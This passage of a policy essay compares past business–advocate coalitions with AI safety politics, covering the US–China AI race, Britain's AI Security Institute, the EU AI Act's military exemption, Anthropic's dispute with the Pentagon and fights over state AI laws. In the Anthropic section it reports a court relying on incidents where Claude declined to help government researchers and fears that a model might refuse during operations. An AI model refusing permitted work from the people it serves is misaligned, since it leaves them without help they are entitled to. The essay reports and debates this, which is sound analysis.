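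The export limits lasted longer. In 1996 the administration moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and offered to let companies export somewhat stronger products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. This offer could have split the coalition, because IBM led a group of companies willing to develop such systems while civil-liberties groups rejected the idea. But customers showed little interest, and most of the industry kept campaigning for freer exports.

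The coalition also tried to pass its own law, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, which would have loosened export limits and protected the right to use strong encryption within the United States. More than half of the House co-sponsored it by 1999, and according to Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015), that right "almost became law". But several committees had jurisdiction over the bill, and in 1997 the House Intelligence Committee rewrote it to require access for the police, which reversed its purpose. The House never voted on it. In January 2000 the administration used regulation to give the companies most of what they wanted, allowing them to export ordinary commercial encryption of any strength to most of the world after a technical review.

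The coalition's opponents were security agencies, so it had to argue about security as well as liberty. It said that weak encryption left American banks and companies open to criminals and foreign spies. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, most of whose members had received classified briefings, agreed that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The growth of online commerce strengthened the argument. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat* notes that policymakers endorsed strong encryption for its benefits to the economy, security and civil liberties.

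The agencies still wanted access to encrypted data. According to Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy*, the FBI later tried to force Apple to unlock a suspect's iPhone. Privacy advocates also discovered that their business partners shared only some of their goals. Companies could now encrypt customers' messages and payments, but they could also collect and sell personal data, and Congress passed no general privacy law to stop them. Concern about corporate surveillance is part of the background to Signal's *NDSS keynote*, in which the organisation behind the encrypted messaging service argues against repeating the 1990s strategy.

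### The US Climate Action Partnership

Under a cap-and-trade system, a government sets a falling limit on total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit within it. Congress adopted one in 1990 for power-station pollution that causes acid rain, and emissions fell further and more cheaply than expected. Fred Krupp, who led the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), worked on that plan with the first Bush White House and an electricity executive, Jim Rogers. Krupp hoped to repeat the success with greenhouse gases.

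In January 2007 Krupp's group, the NRDC and other environmental organisations launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) with the heads of large companies. Members paid $100,000 a year, and their leaders took part in long negotiations over targets and how to share out emission permits. They published a detailed plan on 15 January 2009, just before Barack Obama became president. Democrats from coal and oil states were likely to vote against any bill to limit emissions, so USCAP expected its business members to win over Republicans.

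Henry Waxman and Edward Markey based their climate bill on the USCAP plan, and the House passed it on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. But the bargaining to reach a majority had changed the bill's terms. In February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and the equipment maker Caterpillar left USCAP. ConocoPhillips (2010) complained that the bills treated transport fuels unfairly and ignored natural gas, though it said it still supported mandatory federal limits. BP objected to concessions that lawmakers had made to coal, according to AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010).

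While BP and ConocoPhillips were in USCAP, they also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, as did Shell, which stayed in USCAP. The institute had organised rallies against cap and trade, as Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010) points out. In July 2010 the Democratic leader in the Senate, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote on the bill, which no Republican senator would support.

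The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, argues that the bargain constrained environmental groups more than businesses. A chief executive could negotiate the best available terms inside USCAP while a trade association fought the bill outside. Environmental leaders had to defend whatever they had agreed to, or the partnership would collapse. They therefore kept making concessions on free permits for polluters, and had no fallback when their partners failed to deliver Republican votes in the Senate.

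She also compares the climate campaign with the one for Obama's health care law, which passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations, spent $47 million over two years on a network that pressed members of Congress in their own districts. It wanted a public insurance plan but kept supporting the bill after legislators dropped that plan. Climate campaigners spent more, mostly on national advertising with vague slogans about jobs and clean energy. One climate organisation alone had $80 million to $100 million a year. Yet in a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents said it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year, and activists from the new Tea Party movement confronted legislators at public meetings that summer.

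Eric Pooley, who had written a book about the campaign before joining EDF, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that Skocpol was blaming the most effective part of the effort. He argued that USCAP ended big business's veto over climate legislation and did more than anything else to get the bill through the House. He said its members had always known they would also need unions, churches and veterans, but those alliances proved weak, and many environmental groups with local supporters stayed out because they disliked the bill. Pooley called this a failure of execution and said the campaign had no time to build a movement before its opportunity passed. He also faulted Obama for putting health care first.

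Joe Romm, a climate blogger, blamed the bill's failure on Obama and the Senate's 60-vote requirement. In Grist he cited Pooley's account of a March 2009 meeting where Reid suggested passing the bill through a budget procedure that needs only 51 votes. Rogers and Krupp talked him out of it. Rogers saw the 60-vote threshold as insurance that the final bill would suit his company. If the account is right, the alliance with business helped rule out the easiest way to pass the bill. But Skocpol replied in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that the budget procedure was never available. In April 2009 more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted with Republicans to forbid its use for climate legislation.

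Skocpol's account of the unequal bargain is convincing, and the departures in 2010 support it, but her comparison with health care is less convincing. Democrats had wanted a health law for decades and passed it without any Republican votes in the Senate, while the climate bill lost 44 Democrats in the House alone. A network like Health Care for America Now might have kept the support of wavering Democrats, but this would have been much harder in a state that depended on coal. Skocpol's proposed carbon tax, which would return most of the money to citizens as a yearly cheque, would be easier for voters to understand, but Romm doubted that even a majority of Democrats would have supported a similar plan, because business would have opposed it.

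### Blocking a rule and building a law

The table compares the coalitions on their task, what business stood to gain, and what members did when the terms changed.

| | Ozone | Encryption | USCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build a treaty | Block Clipper and remove export limits | Build a national law |
| Gain for business | A market for expensive substitutes | Foreign sales | Free permits for some; refiners expected to lose |
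| If the coalition failed | Stricter American rules were likely | Export limits would continue | Companies could keep emitting, though the EPA might act |
| When terms changed | DuPont resisted some limits but kept supporting the treaty | Some companies accepted a compromise in 1996, but most kept campaigning | Three companies left in February 2010 |
| Result | Treaty in 1987, later strengthened | Clipper failed; most controls gone by 2000 | Passed the House, no vote in the Senate |

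The encryption campaign is the clearest example of how blocking a policy is easier than enacting one, which has also been true of AI legislation. The same groups that helped defeat Clipper could not pass their own bill, even with a majority of the House as co-sponsors, because a single committee rewrote it into something they opposed. They succeeded against the export limits because the administration could remove them on its own.

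Companies also seem to be better at stopping a law than at passing one. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* summarises his study with Ashwin Rode of lobbying on the Waxman–Markey bill. The study compared companies' share prices with a betting market on the bill's chances. If a company's shares fell when the bill looked more likely to pass, investors evidently expected the bill to hurt the company. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, although those that expected to gain spent more. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reports an estimate that lobbying cut the bill's chances from 55 to 42 percent. The exact numbers depend on a model of how lobbying works and on how well bettors judged the bill's chances in the Senate.

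The ozone coalition did achieve results, but under unusually good conditions. A few large producers stood to gain, and the costs were spread thinly over many users. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would do the reverse, concentrating costs and scattering benefits. DuPont also expected worse terms if the treaty failed. That threat was weaker for USCAP's companies. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases, but opponents of the bill hoped to remove that power, and Republicans in Congress tried to after 2010.

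Business members stayed as long as the agreement served them better than leaving. DuPont needed new plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars to make its substitutes, and those plants would be profitable only if governments kept restricting CFCs. BP and ConocoPhillips could leave USCAP by not renewing their membership, and they already had another organisation to lobby for them.

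## Whether a security alliance makes AI safer or feeds an arms race

DuPont stayed in the ozone coalition because the treaty served its business. Security officials also have their own goal of keeping their country stronger than its rivals. AI safety advocates disagree about whether officials with that goal can make AI development more cautious.

Supporters of an alliance expect officials to slow dangerous AI development and improve its security. An official who believes a model could help someone attack a power grid will want experts to test it and will try to keep its weights away from hostile states. Critics answer that the same official will want the American military to have the model first. They think that advocates who call AI a national security threat help justify bigger budgets and a faster race, and that officials will abandon caution whenever it slows their own side.

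The two sides can agree about what officials want and still disagree about the value of an American lead. Supporters see a lead as time for developers to test and fix their systems. Critics doubt that any government would use it that way. They also point out that measures to make one country more secure can make the world less secure, because other countries respond. If China feared that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, it might cut corners in its own programme. And if AI improves gradually, without a decisive breakthrough, the leader would have to keep racing or threaten force to stay ahead.

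Some critics also question how much a technological lead helps in war. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Afghanistan and still left in 2021, because countries rarely commit everything they have to a war. If technology decides fewer wars than hawks suppose, a government gives up less by slowing AI development. However, Afghanistan is a poor guide to a war over Taiwan, where both sides would have advanced weapons and much more at stake.

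### From a threat to a race

The critics say that officials who see Chinese AI as a threat impose controls, which push the two countries' industries apart. In their account, each government then speeds up its own programme, and suspicion makes it harder to agree on limits.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives detailed evidence on how politicians came to see a threat. It draws on research that its author carried out with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and two others. They date American fears of a race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies then used those fears to support very different requests:

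- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
- Palantir and Scale AI called for more military spending on AI, and both won large contracts from the Defense Department.
- Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned Californians that SB 1047 would let China take the lead.
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on President Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited competition with China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

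Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But the threat has not led to one consistent policy. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to stop China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, before the United States did. Trump's advisers mostly doubted that AGI was close. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, thought America would win if the world ran on American technology, so he preferred Chinese systems to run on American chips. Fear of China seems to make politicians more receptive to whatever the speaker already wanted. This supports the critics' complaint about lending arguments to others, but it weakens their claim that a threat leads to controls.

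The evidence that export controls cause decoupling is mixed. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main American controls, and relaxing the controls did not reverse the trend. In November 2026, almost a year after Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" because the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The controls probably sped up a separation that Beijing already wanted, and may have convinced Chinese buyers that American supplies would never be reliable.

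Signs of a faster Chinese programme are harder to find. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, it focuses on spreading AI through the economy and coping with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, but the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

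This evidence complicates both sides' arguments. If China is not racing to build AGI, the hawks have exaggerated the race, but the controls have not yet provoked the one that critics feared. Supporters of the controls could argue that Chinese developers would spend more on large models if they could buy the chips. Published plans also reveal little about secret military work.

The US Defense Department's annual request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but this is still far less than the hundreds of billions that American companies are spending on data centres. The companies compete mainly with one another and would probably have built most of those data centres without a Chinese rival. The race with China has mattered more as an argument for removing obstacles such as state AI laws.

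Hostility has made it harder for people who want an agreement to argue for one. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In 2026 American conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing on a panel with two Chinese scientists. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Yet within months he was leading talks on AI with China, so hostile language did not prevent negotiations.

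### Whether safety money fed the rivalry

Companies could see for themselves, without AI safety advocates, that China was a useful argument. Critics more specifically accuse organisations with safety funding of making the rivalry worse. Open Philanthropy funded both the Georgetown think tank CSET and RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military. Transformer names both among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

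AI safety advocates contributed to the design of chip controls, and officials also adopted their idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else. Nick Bostrom had made the term familiar in *Superintelligence*. Someone who worries about extinction may conclude from this idea that nobody should build such a system until people can control it, while a defence official may conclude that the United States must build it first.

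Some people who feared AI reached the same conclusion as the official. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy projects to beat China, and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that democracies scale up quickly while denying their rivals chips, a strategy he credited to a RAND draft.

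Defenders reply that Washington's hawks drew their views from other sources. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created. In its 2021 report, the commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Schmidt has funded some safety work, but he had spent decades in the technology industry and seems to see AI much as earlier strategists saw the atomic bomb, as a dangerous weapon that America should have first. The commission did have a link to the safety community through Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, who worked on it.

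Safety funders also paid for work that discouraged hawkishness. In June 2023 Helen Toner of CSET and two co-authors argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans overestimated Chinese AI and would not lose their lead because of regulation. Transformer, which published the account of the race narrative, depends on funding from the same foundation. But officials could act on the proposals to restrict chips, while the articles sceptical of the race mostly gave them reasons to do less. The funding therefore probably did more to increase the rivalry under Biden than to restrain it, although the commission's report suggests that much of the rivalry would have developed anyway.

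### What caution costs

Supporters of the controls think they give American developers more time for safety work. With a year's lead over Chinese developers, they can spend several months on tests and safeguards and still be first.

The controls reduce risk only if somebody uses the extra time they provide to make AI safer. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, but the Trump administration has not required one. David Sacks cited the American lead, which he put at six to nine months, to argue against regulation. If officials always think the lead is too short to give any of it up, nobody will use that time for safety.

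Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in late 2025 that moderate safety rules would barely reduce the American lead over China in AI. He estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that the rules then under discussion would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model. The same budget would buy about 1 percent less training, so the American advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.9 times. He thought selling advanced chips to China would reduce the lead far more than safety rules would.

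The essayist Rohit Krishnan objected that the direct cost of compliance is a poor measure of the total cost of regulation. Rules also cause delay and tend to accumulate, so a law that looks cheap when it passes may become expensive later. The objection is a good reason to distrust a figure as precise as 1 percent, but even if the rules doubled the cost of training, the United States' tenfold lead would only shrink to fivefold on Alexander's numbers.

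Delay is harder to absorb, because American models are ahead by months, not by a factor of ten. A six-month pause by the United States alone would use up most or all of the lead that Sacks described. Security officials can also cause delays, as in the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models, when the company lost about 5 percent of a year. Alexander's reply works for audits and incident reports but not for a pause, which would need China's agreement or a longer lead.

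Other critics accept that governments will treat AI as a security matter but want them to do so selectively. Officials could concentrate on a few dangers, such as the open release of models that help people make weapons, and leave ordinary commercial progress alone. China would then have less reason to see every American advance as a military threat. But security risks are hard to separate from commercial progress, because the same general-purpose model may help a chemist, a hacker and an army.

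### Britain's AI Security Institute

Past dealings between safety and security officials are better evidence than predictions about their motives. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. Its priorities would include chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

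Safety advocates lost little from the announcement, though it looked like a defeat. The institute kept its staff and went on testing models and studying how developers might lose control of them. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. AI ethics and civil rights groups lost much more, because they worked on bias. Advocates who want both a security alliance and a broad public coalition can expect those groups to remember that loss.

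American politics may explain the timing of the British institute's change of name better than pressure from British security officials does. Three days before the change, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance had criticised excessive regulation. In June 2025 the Trump administration also dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Security" gave the British institute a purpose that the Trump administration could accept. But the new name did not give the institute the power to make a company submit a model. Advocates wanted it to have that power, and a closer connection with security agencies might have helped them obtain it.

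### The military exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military systems. The member states' governments added defence and national security, and the European Parliament accepted the wider exemption in the final negotiations of December 2023. The governments had a legal argument for the change, since the EU's treaties leave national security to its members.

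The exemption has limits. If the police or a hospital later use an army's system, the Act applies to that use. It also covers systems that serve both civilian and military purposes. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market still has duties under the Act if it also sells the model to a defence ministry. But a system that a contractor builds only for an army may fall entirely outside the Act, however autonomous it is.

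Neither safety advocates nor any alliance between them and security officials produced this exemption. It shows that when others write the rules, the security community wants strict duties for companies and none for itself. Advocates probably could not have removed the exemption without losing the Act, because the governments that insisted on it also had to approve the law. Someone who worries mainly about commercial frontier models could accept the exemption to get the Act, but someone who thinks a loss of control is most likely to begin in a military system would judge it much more harshly.

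### Anthropic and the Defense Department

European governments exempted their armies from a law, whereas in the United States Anthropic tried to restrict the Defense Department's use of its model, Claude, by contract. The contract was worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

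A single company has little power to restrict a customer that can go to a competitor the same day. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Defence contractors would have to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

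Officials did not consistently treat Anthropic as a danger. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make the company provide its technology. A month after the designation, the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

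Hegseth's formal decision of 3 March relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
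| Who can pose a risk | An adversary | Any person, even without hostile intent |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation permanently blocked | Designation upheld |

Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. The appeals court did not find that Anthropic had bad motives. It relied partly on two incidents, one in which Claude declined to help researchers at a government agency and another in which Anthropic said that an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die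 if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. This reasoning could affect safety work well beyond one contract. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and safety advocates want them to do so more reliably, but a department that accepts the majority's view can treat such a safeguard as a defect. The department's concern is serious, because a commander cannot plan around a tool that may stop working during a battle. But it could have met that concern by buying from another company, which Lin said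 it was entitled to do.

Security experts disagree about the case. On 20 October, 17 former senior officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They argued that developers would stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump took the department's side, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. Anthropic's opponents thus used warnings it had made to encourage caution as a reason to exclude it.

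The case was still open in late November. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would grant one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the department can tell its contractors to remove Anthropic's products, but they don't have to comply without a written instruction from a contracting officer.

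The dispute is the best evidence for the critics' view that security officials resist limits on their own use of AI, but it doesn't show that they resist every safety measure. In June, while the lawsuits continued, Trump signed the order on testing frontier models and gave the NSA a central role in it. His administration wanted to know what commercial models could do, but objected when a developer restricted their military use. Advocates can expect much more help from these officials with testing and security than with limits on weapons or surveillance.

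### Washington and Beijing start to talk

The critics' most serious prediction is that rivalry will make an international agreement impossible. In May 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would start talks on AI. The first exchange took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Their announcements were nearly identical, except that the Americans called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese called it AI.

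Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the kinds of incident and the information that each side would share were unclear. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Both subjects are central to safety advocates. But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) observes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

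Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. No written statement from the meeting contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

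The talks do show that controls and negotiations can proceed together. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the Commerce Department closed the gap in its rules on rented chips. Military contacts also increased that month. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, who has long advocated a hard line on China, said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

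It is much less clear that a security alliance brought about the talks. The Treasury led them, and they grew out of trade negotiations. Bessent did become interested in AI risk after the April alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, which began as a worry about cyber attacks on banks. Supporters of chip controls might claim that American strength made China willing to negotiate, but Chinese state media and commentators said Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its lead.

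Neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may build. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. An incident channel can still help rivals tell an accident from an attack while they compete. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but took nine more years to agree on limits to their missiles.

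## Whether partners' demands block agreements: the fight over state AI laws

The federal government has set no limit on what American AI companies may build, so the strictest rules on frontier models in the United States are state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Since 2025, technology companies have asked Congress to override state AI laws, but a coalition of AI safety advocates, unions, child-safety groups, state officials and populists has stopped every attempt in Congress. Critics say that in June 2026 the coalition also helped block the best federal safety rules on offer.

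The companies complain that 50 legislatures can each write different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. Such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democrats could not block the ban alone. But budget bills must concern federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort, tied the ban to broadband subsidies. States that kept enforcing their AI laws could lose these subsidies. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) opposed this arrangement a week before the vote, arguing that it would damage public trust.

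The ban's other opponents wanted to protect different things:

- Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wanted to keep their states' power to protect residents.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn and the music industry wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against AI copies of performers' voices.
- Child-safety groups feared for state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes.
- Unions wanted states to remain free to regulate software that manages workers.
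- Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, objected to freeing technology companies from state regulation for a decade.
- AI safety advocates wanted to protect the frontier bills that California and New York were considering.

Cruz needed nearly all of the Senate's 53 Republicans, and a few, including Josh Hawley and Susan Collins, already opposed him, so Blackburn's vote became decisive. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to spare state laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups and conservative activists objected that companies would use this condition to challenge the laws the deal was meant to spare. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the ban.

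Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium on state AI laws. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for deletion once he had lost. The final bargaining was about protections for children and musicians, and catastrophic risk seems to have played little part in it.

Blackburn never objected to preemption itself. In March 2026 she proposed her own bill to override state AI laws while protecting "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", a slogan of Davis's (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). According to her office's summary, the bill would require large developers to manage catastrophic risks and report to the Department of Homeland Security, but it would override states' own laws on catastrophic risk. Blackburn, whose change of mind had defeated the moratorium, was thus willing to give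 up the state laws that safety advocates had joined the coalition to protect.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republican leaders looked for a way to put it into the National Defense Authorization Act and Trump called for a single federal standard. Attorneys general, state legislators and the more than 250 organisations that Demand Progress had convened protested again. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that preemption would not go into the defence bill.

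Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December that created a task force to sue states and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. But the administration could influence state legislators without winning in court.

In Utah, for example, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, proposed a law that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration's resistance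 also stalled bills in Louisiana and Missouri, AP reported in *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). In May Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, though the state had its own doubts about the original.

The coalition could defeat a clause in Congress, where one vote settled the matter, but it had no comparable way to protect bills in dozens of state legislatures. Despite his defiance, Fiefia unseated a Republican state senator in June with 69.5 percent of the primary vote.

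### What the June draft offered

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, which had offered safety advocates nothing, the draft would have turned the main state laws on frontier models into federal law and added to them.

Large developers would have owed much the same safety plans and incident reports as under SB 53. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, and the accompanying *Section-by-Section Summary* describe several provisions stronger than California's:

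- Developers would hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), who would also judge whether a company's plan reduced the risk enough, including the risk of losing control.
- Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, not just for each violation.
- Contractors as well as employees would have protection from retaliation if they reported violations.
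- Congress would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million.
- State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, so that an indifferent administration could not simply ignore them.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that auditors would have checked companies every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. SB 53 requires no audits, so this was a substantial offer to advocates.

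The draft would also have required employers planning mass layoffs to say whether AI was a substantial factor and to estimate its share of the job losses, much as Hawley and Mark Warner had proposed. The rest of the workforce section consisted mostly of surveys, forecasts and studies. The Labor Department would have studied a possible programme to help displaced workers, but the draft did not create one.

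In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate the development of AI models. They would have kept their laws on how people use AI systems and their general laws on civil rights, employment, privacy and child abuse images, and people could still have sued over defective products. Trahan's office listed two Californian laws that the draft would override in whole or part, AB 2013 on disclosing training data and another on watermarks for AI-generated images, audio and video. According to Broadband Breakfast, the new transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

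### The campaign against it

Much of the opposition formed before the sponsors published the bill's text. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode, Public Citizen and other groups began a petition against the bill in Massachusetts. It had more than 3,800 signatures when MacKenzie announced it in *Voters Warn Trahan*. A letter from Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, listed laws that preemption might threaten, including a Massachusetts ban on sexual deepfakes and state rules on designing products for children.

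Opposition grew quickly after the draft was published. The AFL-CIO criticised the preemption clause, and Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists the service workers' union SEIU among the signatories of another letter. With ARI's help, a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican organised a protest by 203 state legislators from 42 states. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Two technology trade groups supported the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the safety provisions did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

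The state legislators made the best legal argument, predicting that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court against laws it was meant to spare. The line between developing a model and using it is hard to draw. If a state required companies to test chatbots for harm to children, a company could argue that the requirement regulated how it trained its models. The state might win, but the lawsuit could last for most of the three years.

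ARI's advertisements left out this argument. MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes two of them, which ran in Trahan's district at a cost of at least $100,000. The first cut from footage of 1960s civil-rights marches to a warning that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights", and told viewers Trahan was "taking their side". The second played "Amazing Grace" over ominous headlines. Leicht says the campaign linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one advertisement ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

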